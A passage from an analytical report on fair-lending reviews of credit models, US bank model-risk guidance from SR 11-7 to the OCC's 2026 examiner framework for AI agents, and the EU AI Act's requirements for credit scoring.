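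Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the firm finished its analysis. The firm instead recommended that Upstart apply the method to future versions. When an outside review takes longer than the lender's update cycle, the lender will have changed its model by the time the review ends.

### The disagreement over accuracy

Upstart rejected the 10-point range. It preferred to run both models on the same test data at least 15 times and check whether one was consistently better. In an invented example where lower scores are better, the current model scores 470, 490, 500, 510 and 530 in five tests, for an average of 500 and a standard error of 10. An alternative scores 5 points worse each time, so it averages 505. Relman Colfax would accept the alternative because 505 is within the range. Upstart would reject it because it did worse in all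 five tests.

Upstart's comparison is the better test of whether a model is less accurate, because it removes the variation that affects both models. The company also had a commercial argument, since it depends on banks and investors who pay for accurate predictions and would bear any loss.

Relman Colfax replied that a difference can be real but too small to matter. In one experiment, an alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same years as its training data but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The firm urged caution about this result because the experiment used a simplified model and information from later loans had influenced the choice of variables.

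Upstart's rule also makes it hard for any alternative to replace the current model. Its engineers had tuned the current model to minimise the error score, so a model tuned partly for fairness will usually score a little worse. Relman Colfax's final report (2024) warns that even an elaborate testing procedure could become "window-dressing" if the lender almost never adopts the alternatives it finds. Upstart said that its approach could substantially reduce disparities, but Relman Colfax did not verify this.

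Relman Colfax's range has a weakness too. It measures uncertainty in the average, so it narrows as the number of tests grows. With 15 tests it would shrink to about 5 points, but a 6-point loss would cost an investor the same. Model 2 happened to fit within either range, but another model might not.

More data could help measure how much accuracy an alternative model loses, but could not settle how much a lender should have to give up for fairer approvals. Regulators' guidance said only that the alternative must "reasonably" serve the business need as well as the existing model, and Relman Colfax knew of no court decision on a comparable case. The firm thought a court might well accept its approach, but conceded that a court could side with Upstart or require the lender to give up even more accuracy. The agreement let Relman Colfax decide what to recommend, but gave nobody the power to make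 Upstart follow the recommendations.

A lender and its checkers would do better to agree on how much accuracy they will give up before the search begins. Some lenders already do this, using the loss they would tolerate in an ageing model before rebuilding it, such as 5%. The limit is still a judgment, but the lender can't adjust it after seeing which model would be chosen.

The examination led Upstart to adopt the 0.90 threshold and improve the disparity tests it runs before each model update. The company also developed a new search technique but, citing operating costs, planned to use it for approval gaps mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80.

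### Telling applicants why

Refused applicants have no access to approval ratios, but US law entitles them to know why the lender refused them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days of a completed application. The lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. (EU law has its own rights to an explanation.)

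A lender using a traditional scorecard can look up where an applicant lost the most points. Upstart's model had more than 1,500 variables, which can affect one another. Lenders with models like this often use a second tool to estimate which inputs mattered, and that estimate can be wrong.

Suppose the hypothetical lender's model refuses anyone who has either high debts or a short credit history, and an applicant has both. Changing one input at a time would show no effect from either, because the other still causes a refusal, while a tool that averages over all combinations would assign them equal weight. If the notice mentions only debts, the applicant might pay them off and be refused again. The lender could detect this problem by rerunning the application with the stated reason for refusal corrected.

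In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that a complex model does not excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons. It also warned that explanations produced after a model's decision only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate them. In a second circular, in 2023, it added that a lender can't tick the nearest reason on the Bureau's sample form if the real reason is something else.

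### The Apple Card and Earnest

In 2019 a software entrepreneur complained that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they shared their finances. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit profiles generally got similar results, and the bank could identify the factors behind the decisions that customers had complained about. However, the department criticised the bank's customer service and transparency.

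Comparing people with similar credit profiles is a good way to test whether a lender treats them differently. Relman Colfax had avoided adjusting for credit profiles because doing so can hide a disparity caused by the credit criteria themselves. A lender could pass New York's comparison and still have an adverse impact ratio of 0.77.

The Massachusetts attorney general alleged that Earnest Operations, a student lender, had not tested its models for disparate impact and had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college as an input. In the July 2025 settlement, Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, test its models for unfair outcomes, maintain internal controls and risk assessments for them, and report regularly to the attorney general. These duties are less detailed than Relman Colfax's method, but the attorney general can enforce them,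 while LDF and SBPC had no such power over Upstart.

### US law since 2025

The federal government has since abandoned disparate impact, the legal theory behind most of the Upstart tests. In April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule, first proposed in November 2025, that removes disparate impact from Regulation B. The rule took effect on 21 July. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the CFPB reasons that a ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race does not cover the unintended effects of an action. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). Bank supervisors have withdrawn their examination guidance on credit scoring.

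The new rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lend on better terms to disadvantaged groups. Upstart had proposed one during the dispute over accuracy, but LDF, SBPC and Relman Colfax declined to endorse it. For-profit lenders are now barely able to offer these programmes, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an analysis by the consumer advocacy group NCLC.

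Courts may not accept the Bureau's reading of the law, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued to challenge the changes on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Theirs was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

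For now, US law still prohibits lenders from using race or a close proxy for it, and states can enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest. The Fair Housing Act separately covers home loans, and the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. Lenders must also still give refused applicants specific reasons, because that duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, not the circulars.

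## US bank guidance on models, from SR 11-7 to the 2026 examiner framework

Outside reviews like Relman Colfax's are rare. Banks mostly check their own models, and government examiners then assess those checks. From 2011 to April 2026, the main US guidance on these checks was SR 11-7, written by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Its replacement leaves out AI agents. In November 2026 the OCC published a separate framework that covers them, but it guides examiners and creates no expectations for banks.

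### What SR 11-7 covered

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs can include expert judgment as long as the output is a number. Systems that produce credit scores or forecast a bank's losses in a recession are models under this definition.

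A model can do harm if it is wrong, or if a bank uses a sound model for the wrong job, such as scoring students with a model built on homeowners' records. The agencies expected banks to manage both risks, and to do more where models had more influence on their finances. Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, points out that the agencies set no minimum bank size. The guidance therefore covered small banks too, although a bank with a few simple models could do much less. The FDIC, which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance in 2017.

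### One credit model, step by step

Suppose a bank wants a model that estimates the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default within two years. (The figures are invented.)

The developers start by writing down the model's purpose, which is to score first-time applicants for loans of up to $20,000. They document the theory and the data, compare the model with other approaches, and test extreme inputs to find where it becomes unreliable. They find that it does badly on applicants with less than a year of credit history. One remedy in SR 11-7 is to limit a model's use, so the bank sends those applicants to a loan officer.

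The bank then enters the model in its inventory, a list of all the models it uses, is developing or has recently retired. The entry records the model's purpose, inputs and restrictions, and who built and validated it. An inventory also shows what models have in common. If twelve of the bank's models use the same credit bureau's data, one error in that data could distort all twelve, and nobody would notice this by checking each model separately.

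Before launch, people who did not build the model validate it. They examine its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, assumptions and data make sense. For example, if all the training data come from years of low unemployment, they might ask how the model performs on data from a recession. After launch, the bank uses ongoing monitoring to check that the model still runs as intended and that conditions have not changed. If the share of self-employed applicants rises from 10% to 30%, the bank is relying on scores for a kind of borrower who was rare in the training data.

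The remaining part of validation, outcomes analysis, compares forecasts with what happened. Two years after launch, the bank groups its loans by the forecast chance of default:

| Forecast chance of default | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | 100 | 104 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 100 | 160 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 190 |

If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation of each total is about 10. Chance easily explains the 4 extra defaults in the safest group, but not the 60 and 90 in the two riskier groups. The model still ranks borrowers correctly, since the groups with higher forecasts default more often, but it underestimates how risky the weaker borrowers are. If each default costs $6,000, those 150 extra defaults cost the bank $900,000 that it had not priced into its loans.

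A recession could produce the same pattern, because it makes many borrowers default at the same time, so the validators have to find the cause before the bank recalibrates or rebuilds the model. The agencies expected banks to review every model at least once a year, but the full results for any loan take two years to arrive. Until then, the bank depends on monitoring and the limits it has set.

### Effective challenge

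These checks help only if the bank acts on the results. SR 11-7's guiding principle is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get the model changed. Nagaraj and Lee base their test for checkers of AI agents on this principle, looking at the checkers' incentives, competence and influence.

Challengers have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and the bank does not pay them for getting models approved. Competence means enough technical knowledge to criticise the work. Influence comes from formal authority, standing within the organisation and senior management's support. Suppose the validators report the 60 extra defaults, but the head of lending does not want to raise interest rates. If the validators work for the head of lending, or cannot restrict the model's use, the bank will probably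 carry on as before.

The people who use a model also challenge it, but the agencies warned that they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. Loan officers on commission, for example, will complain when the model refuses a good customer but have little reason to complain when it approves a bad one. An AI agent removes some of this informal criticism, because there may be no loan officer to notice anything odd.

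### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The credit model would go through much the same steps under the new text. The main differences are in which banks and systems it covers, and how firmly:

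| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Quantitative methods that produce estimates | Only "complex" ones; not simple arithmetic or rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
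| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Wording | What banks "should" do | What "sound practice" involves |

A smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models may still find the guidance relevant. At any bank, the effort put into managing a model's risk should depend on the model's materiality, which combines its purpose with its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to identify the model and watch whether it becomes more important.

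Validation has also become more flexible. Banks should still generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent business need can use a model before validation if it takes precautions, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The agencies now judge validation by its rigour rather than by the validators' position in the organisation. Effective challenge still requires "sufficient independence", but a bank has more freedom to decide what that means.

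The guidance states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The legal position was already similar, although the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists this disclaimer among the main changes. Under a 2021 OCC regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, examiners may not formally criticise a bank for failing to comply with guidance, but they may still cite guidance as an example of safe conduct. Regulators can also act if poor model risk management leads a bank to break the law or engage in "unsafe or unsound" practices.

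The OCC said the April change was part of its effort to reduce unnecessary burdens (OCC, 2026). There is some evidence that the old guidance had become a checklist. *Model Risk Management* (OCC, 2026) notes that in 2025 the OCC had to explain that it did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

### The exclusion of AI agents

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to use their general risk management to determine the right controls for these systems. Other machine-learning models remain covered, so a large bank that used a credit model like Upstart's would still have guidance on validating it.

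If the hypothetical lender's loan agent relies on a conventional credit model, the exclusion means that SR 26-2 applies to the score but not to what the agent does with it. Validators could show that the scores are accurate without checking whether the agent pays the right person or freezes the right account.

Bringing agents back into the guidance would not fully solve this. A payment is not a quantitative estimate, so an agent that only makes payments does not fit the definition of a model. An agent that follows simple rules would also fall outside it, because SR 26-2 excludes most rule-based software. Knight Capital's router would fall outside it too, because it did not estimate anything.

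In April the agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". It is unclear whether they have issued it. Stanley (2026) reports in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators had signalled that the technology was changing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but argues that banks must face the risks anyway.

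### The November 2026 examiner framework

The OCC went further on its own on 4 November, when it issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. A recent executive order uses the term "super intelligence", which in the framework covers everything that US law calls artificial intelligence, including ordinary chatbots. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved it.

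The framework has sixteen components, grouped under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Suppose a bank wants an agent that follows simple rules to pay its suppliers. The agent pays an invoice if the supplier, amount and order number match the bank's records.

Under the purpose pillar, the bank may document what the agent is and isn't for, who or what can start it, which data and systems it can reach, which actions it can take, and when a person should review or suspend it. Morrison Foerster notes that the bank could do this before launch and again after any material change. The bank might, for example, let the agent pay existing suppliers up to $50,000 per invoice, but not add suppliers or change their bank details. An examiner could then compare the agent's actual permissions with the document.

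The risk pillar covers the consequences of an agent's mistakes. Those consequences affect how much the bank does under the control pillar, which includes human oversight, data governance, privacy, legal compliance and cybersecurity. The OCC suggests treating an agent's permissions as part of its "attack surface", because each extra tool gives an intruder another way to do damage.

The control pillar is also based partly on the model guidance, adjusted for AI systems that can answer the same question differently or that a supplier keeps updating. If a supplier replaces a model every month, an annual validation is out of date for most of the year.

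Oversight covers who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it. The OCC wants examiners to consider rare, harmful events as well as average performance. An agent that makes 40,000 payments a month and gets 99.995% of them right makes two mistakes a month. The error rate is the same whether those mistakes send $500 or $50,000 to the wrong account, so the bank also needs to track the size of errors and where the money went.

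Resilience is the ability to detect a failure, contain it and recover while the bank keeps working. For its more consequential or autonomous systems, a bank may document and test how it would suspend them, what would replace them, and how it would put things right. The replacement matters because a bank with no other way to pay its suppliers while an agent is off will hesitate to use its kill switch. This component also covers outside agents that deal with the bank through the bank's channels, such as the customers' payment agents that concern the UK regulator.

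The assurance pillar is meant to provide evidence that the controls keep working, through testing, documentation, vendor management and internal audit. How rigorous, frequent and independent the tests are can depend on how much is at stake. For the supplier agent, a tester could submit:

- an invoice for $50,001
- the same invoice twice
- a valid invoice with a new bank account number

All three should fail, and the bank should keep dated results. Its documentation would also need to show which version of the rules was running and who approved it. SR 26-2 describes the role of internal auditors as judging whether the checks are rigorous and whether staff follow the policies, so they would not normally repeat the tests. The auditors could pick ten changes to the agent and ask for proof that somebody tested each one before it went live.

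The OCC describes most of this as things a bank "may" or "could" do. An examiner can ask whether the bank has tested its kill switch, but the framework does not require the bank to have one.

### Ranking systems by consequence

The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting AI systems into risk tiers. The OCC suggests classifying a system by its potential consequences, how much agency people have given it and how closely they oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. More specific factors include reversibility, financial impact, permissions and how easily people can explain its results.

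The table applies these factors to three systems. The OCC's example compares only a drafting model with a payment agent, and the rest of the ranking is illustrative.

| | Drafting assistant | Credit model | Supplier payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Large language model | Statistical model | Simple rules |
| Typical error | A wrong figure in an internal memo | A bad loan or an unfair refusal | Money sent to the wrong account |
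| Who acts on the output | The employee, after editing | A loan officer | The agent itself |
| Can the bank reverse it? | Usually | Partly, by reconsidering the application | Often not, once the recipient has moved the money |
| Permissions | Reads internal documents | Reads applicants' data | Sends payments |
| Main US guidance | November framework | SR 26-2, mainly at large banks | November framework |
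| Likely rank | Lowest | Middle | Highest |

The payment agent can rank highest even if it makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose the assistant drafts 200 memos a day, 5% contain an error, and each error costs $15 in staff time to fix. That comes to $150 a day. The agent makes 2,000 payments a day, averaging $20,000 each, and sends one in 20,000 to the wrong account. If the bank recovers none of the money, it loses an average of $2,000 a day, about 13 times as much, although the agent's error rate is a thousand times lower.

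Simple rules also don't protect the bank from bad data. If a fraudster gets into the bank's records and replaces a supplier's account number, every invoice from that supplier will match, and the agent will follow its rules and pay the fraudster each time. An employee might have questioned why a longstanding supplier had suddenly changed banks.

The order can change. An agent that may only pay ten known suppliers, up to $500 each, would probably rank below a credit model that affects thousands of applicants. A credit model would move up if the bank let it approve or refuse applications without a loan officer. Banks therefore need to classify each use separately, even when two uses share a model.

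Ranking systems by consequence directs attention to the right ones, but the ranking depends on somebody's judgment. Two banks could easily disagree about how to rank a payment agent, just as Waghmare and Sufi's reviewer often disagreed with their draft classes. The bank usually assigns the rank, and a lower rank means less work for it. An examiner would therefore need to see the reasons for a rank as well as the rank.

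### Flexibility and its critics

The OCC says the framework contains no enforceable standards. Banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and should adapt their work to the size of the bank and the importance of each system.

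The framework will probably influence banks anyway, because they now know what examiners may ask. *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that within two weeks a lawyer at Polsinelli was advising banks to document what their AI tools are allowed to do, what customer data the tools can reach and who can shut them down. The advice, which applies especially where agents can change account records or carry out transactions, is sensible, but banks don't have to follow it.

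There are good reasons for flexibility. AI agents are changing quickly, and SR 11-7 stayed in place for fifteen years, so detailed rules written now could outlive the systems they describe. A community bank that uses AI to draft letters does not need the same controls as a bank that lets it move millions of dollars. Existing law still applies to whatever an agent does. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools for making sure these systems operate safely.

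In PYMNTS's *OCC and FDIC Set New Test for Unsafe Bank Practices*, Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, argues more broadly that supervision by checklist can distract examiners and executives from financial risks that threaten a bank's survival. This may be true of long lists of paperwork, but some items are worth checking at every bank, as Knight Capital's unconnected position limit showed.

A large bank could send $2 million to fraudsters, or wrongly freeze a thousand customers' accounts, without coming close to failing. If Gould's focus on survival leads examiners to reserve their firmest action for threats to a bank's viability, they may do little about an agent that mainly harms customers.

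Critics also want clearer responsibility. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* challenges banks to name, without first making a phone call, the individual (not a committee or department) accountable for every AI agent in their critical processes. The November framework suggests that banks may assign accountable executives and owners for each use, but doesn't require it. Requiring banks to name one person per agent would add little work, and the rule would not go out of date when the technology changed.

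Coverage is also patchy. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners. Non-bank lenders can fall outside all of these documents. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents banks, had asked for the model risk guidance to apply to AI at both banks and non-banks. Banks would gain from stricter rules for their competitors, but customers have the same interest in correct payments whether or not a bank sends them.

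The most serious problem with the flexible approach is that it makes changes hard to force before a large loss. Suppose an examiner finds a payment agent with no hard limit and no tested kill switch. The examiner cannot cite a breach of SR 26-2, which excludes agents, or of the November framework, which sets no requirements. To force a change, the OCC would have to show that the bank had broken some other law or was engaging in an unsafe practice, which is much easier once the loss has happened.

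US bank regulators could set a binding minimum that is still flexible. They could require a hard limit and a tested kill switch for any agent that can start payments, and each bank could set its own figures, as brokers do under the market access rule. Knight's case suggests that someone outside the bank would also have to test the controls, and the OCC already has examiners who could do that.

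## The EU AI Act's requirements for credit scoring

US bank supervisors can ask whether an AI system has basic controls, but they mostly can't require them. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding requirements for AI that assesses whether people are creditworthy. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027. They don't cover most AI systems that send payments.

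### Which systems are high-risk

The Act's strictest requirements, short of a ban, apply to "high-risk" systems. Apart from AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a system is high-risk only if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes evaluating people's creditworthiness or setting their credit score. *Recital 58*, in the Act's preamble, explains that these scores determine access to money, housing, electricity and telephone services, and that they can perpetuate discrimination or create new forms of it.

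The same entry exempts AI used to detect financial fraud. A typical fraud detector checks for forged identity papers or altered bank statements and does not predict whether the applicant will repay. Payment systems are not on the list. It is about threats to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a payment to the wrong account is mainly a financial loss.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) work through many borderline cases:

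| What the system does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scores people for consumer loans or mortgages | Yes |
| Scores people only for travel loans or premium credit cards | No, because these are not "essential" services |
| Sets interest rates using another system's score | No |
| Scores people and sets their interest rates in one process | Yes |
| Assesses companies from their accounts | No |
| Screens customers for money laundering | No, unless it is linked to a credit assessment and also meant for one |
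| Watches existing borrowers for signs of default | No |

A credit-scoring system stays on the Act's high-risk list even if a loan officer is added, because listing depends only on the system's purpose. The Act exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks, but never one that profiles people, as credit-scoring systems normally do. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

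### A covered model and an uncovered agent

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to score loan applicants and an AI agent to pay out approved loans and freeze accounts suspected of fraud. The Act classifies the model as high-risk but not the agent, so it does not require the bank to log the agent's actions, let a person override them or build in a kill switch. Other EU law on banking, payments and data protection still applies to the agent.

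The weak point in this scheme is that the list covers loan refusals but not account freezes. The Commission's draft counts bank accounts and payment services as essential, and a customer with a frozen account loses both. Recital 58's argument about access to essential services therefore applies to a freeze at least as well as to a refused loan.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) defines financial agents by their ability to start or shape a transaction, so even a simple script can count if it has the authority to pay. The AI Act classifies systems by purpose, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a rule-based payment agent may not count as AI under the Act.

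The hypothetical lender's agent both assesses applicants and sends the money. Under the European Commission's draft, which specifically mentions agents, linked parts would count as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. The lender could not avoid the Act by splitting the assessment across several modules, although a genuinely separate payment module might not be covered. Even if the Act covered the whole agent, it would not clearly require a cap on payments, because its risk rules concern health, safety and fundamental rights.

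### What the provider must do

The Act borrows from EU product safety law, as Almada (2024) explains in *The EU AI Act*. Most duties therefore fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is the provider as well as the user. The provider meets its duties in roughly this order:

| Duty | What the provider does | Property it mainly serves |
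|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identifies and reduces risks, and tests the system against thresholds set in advance | Measurability |
| Data quality | Uses relevant, sufficiently representative data and checks it for bias | Measurability |
| Technical documentation | Records the design, data, tests and known limits, and keeps the file for ten years | Auditability |
| Automatic logging | Builds the system to record events throughout its life | Auditability and monitorability |
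| Human oversight | Lets people understand, override and stop the system | Monitorability |
| Accuracy and robustness | Reaches an "appropriate" level and declares it to customers | Measurability |
| Conformity assessment | Checks the system against the Act, signs a declaration and registers the system | Auditability |
| Monitoring after release | Collects and analyses data on performance | Monitorability |
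| Serious-incident reporting | Informs the authorities within 15 days at most, and investigates | Debuggability, in part |

These duties contain almost no figures other than time limits. The provider must set its test thresholds before testing, so it cannot pick a convenient one afterwards, but the Act does not specify how large a gap in approval rates is acceptable. If the provider requires women's approval rate to be at least 90% of men's, a model with a result of 87% fails. The same model would have passed if the provider had chosen 80%.

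Testing for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity, which EU law normally restricts. The AI Act now allows providers and banks to use such data for this purpose if it is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, would not work. They must protect the data, delete it afterwards and keep other parties from accessing it. That last condition could make an outside examination like Relman Colfax's difficult, unless the provider ran the examiner's tests itself.

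The documentation must show how the system complies, but the Act does not require enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. The logging rule is even vaguer for credit scoring, requiring only that logs help to identify risks and support monitoring. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometrics, the Act lists what the log must contain, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result. A credit scoring provider might argue that a date and a score are enough, but nobody could reconstruct a refusal without the applicant's data and the model version. The rule also does not expressly require logs that staff cannot edit.

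Human oversight under the Act includes a "stop" button or similar procedure, but the Act doesn't limit how long the stop may take or specify how many scores a person should review. It also sets no minimum accuracy. Suppose a model scores pairs of borrowers in which one repays and the other defaults, and it gives the higher score to the one who repays in 74% of pairs. The provider can declare that figure to the bank, but neither can tell from the Act whether it is good enough.

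The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring after release, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties apply. Until then, the provider has to decide what to measure and how often.

Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a credit model counts. But discrimination usually becomes visible only across thousands of decisions, so it is hard to say when the provider became aware of it and the 15-day reporting period began. Technology incidents at financial firms have separate, shorter deadlines. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

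The Act's requirements preserve some evidence for debugging. The provider must also have a written agreement with any company whose model or tools it builds into the system, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. However, the Act does not expressly require anyone to keep old model versions runnable, so a provider could satisfy every duty and still be unable to replay a disputed decision.

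### What the bank must do

A bank that uses someone else's credit model must follow the provider's instructions, feed the model suitable data and tell applicants that it uses AI. It must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do the job. If the bank sees a serious risk, it has to suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

The bank must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It keeps them with its other records under financial services law, which may require a longer period. Six months would be too short for credit, because the bank could have deleted the log of a lending decision by the time the borrower defaults two years later.

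The bank must also assess the model's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers who the model will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Most private companies that use other high-risk systems are exempt from this duty, but lenders that score individuals are not. The bank sends the results to the supervising authority and updates the assessment when circumstances change. It can cross-refer to its data protection assessment rather than repeat it. The duty mainly serves auditability, because it gives a supervisor a record of what the bank expected. It sets no threshold of expected harm above which the bank should not use the model.

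### Who checks

The EU AI Act doesn't require anyone outside the provider to test a credit-scoring system before release. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can need an outside body's assessment. Providers of the other systems assess their own, much as Knight Capital's chief executive certified its controls, though the Act requires far more supporting documentation. By the test that Nagaraj and Lee took from bank supervision, a provider is competent to find flaws in its own model but has little incentive to look for them.

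Outside checks come later, normally from the national financial supervisor if a bank provides or uses the system. The supervisor enforces the Act and can demand the documentation and training data, and in some circumstances the source code. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents through the supervisor, which gives them a legal route to evidence that the two advocacy groups in the Upstart case could get only by agreement. For a large firm, fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

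The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules and guidance for EU bank supervisors, has compared the Act with existing banking and payments law, focusing on credit scoring. It found that existing law already addresses key requirements of the Act, according to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*. The EBA found no significant contradictions between the two, but expected that firms and supervisors would need to do some work to combine them. The Act treats a bank that follows financial governance rules as meeting much of its quality management requirement.

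Linklaters also reports that the European Central Bank found that only a few firms were effectively adapting their data standards to AI models. Data quality is one area where a supervisor could usefully ask for test results instead of relying on a firm's existing policy, which may not have been applied to AI.

### The delay and the missing standards

Unless it is meant for public authorities, a system already in use before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. The European Parliament and Council explain that the provider may keep selling the same type and model to new customers. A lender could therefore launch a credit model in November 2027 and avoid the duties for as long as it made no significant change to the design. Credit models become less accurate as conditions change, so few lenders would keep the same design indefinitely. But lenders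 and supervisors may well disagree about whether retraining a model on new data changes its design.

Technical standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into something testable. If a system meets an official EU standard, the authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal duty. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that the Commission asked the EU's standards bodies for these standards in 2023, and that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

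A quality management standard covers how a company organises its work, so a supervisor cannot use it to judge whether a particular model is accurate enough. It also has limited use for banks that build their own models, because they can mostly meet the quality management duty by following financial governance rules. The standards on data, logging and accuracy matter most for credit scoring.

### The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings

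People with a credit score already have rights under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice have made those rights much stronger.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores for lenders and other companies. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would not have to.

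The GDPR allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. It also requires safeguards, which usually include the right to ask a human to intervene. The ruling leaves some doubt about what "strongly" means. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. If a lender still approved four in ten applicants with poor scores, it would be less clear whether it relied "strongly" on the score.

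The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides what the customer may see.

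The court suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell an applicant that their score would have passed with €200 less in monthly debt payments. That may be more useful than the list of main reasons that US lenders give refused applicants. To give this explanation reliably, the company has to rerun the same model version with the changed figure. The ruling therefore gives companies a practical reason to keep old versions runnable, which the AI Act does not expressly require.

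Data protection law may also apply to the bank's payment agent. If the agent freezes a customer's account without human involvement, the freeze could well count as an automated decision with a significant effect. The customer could then ask for an explanation, even though the agent is not high-risk under the AI Act.

### Cost and vagueness

The main objection to the Act is its cost. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission estimates extra compliance costs of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. At the top of that range, the cost per application would be about €0.40 for a bank with 100,000 applications and about €40 for a small lender with 1,000. The European Parliament and Council accept that the burden has been heavier than expected, and blame late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. They have allowed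 smaller firms to submit simpler documentation.

The cost of compliance is reasonable for a large lender, which should already be testing and documenting its models. A small lender may find it cheaper to buy a model from a provider that spreads the cost over many customers than to build its own. It would still have to pay for its own oversight and fundamental rights assessment.

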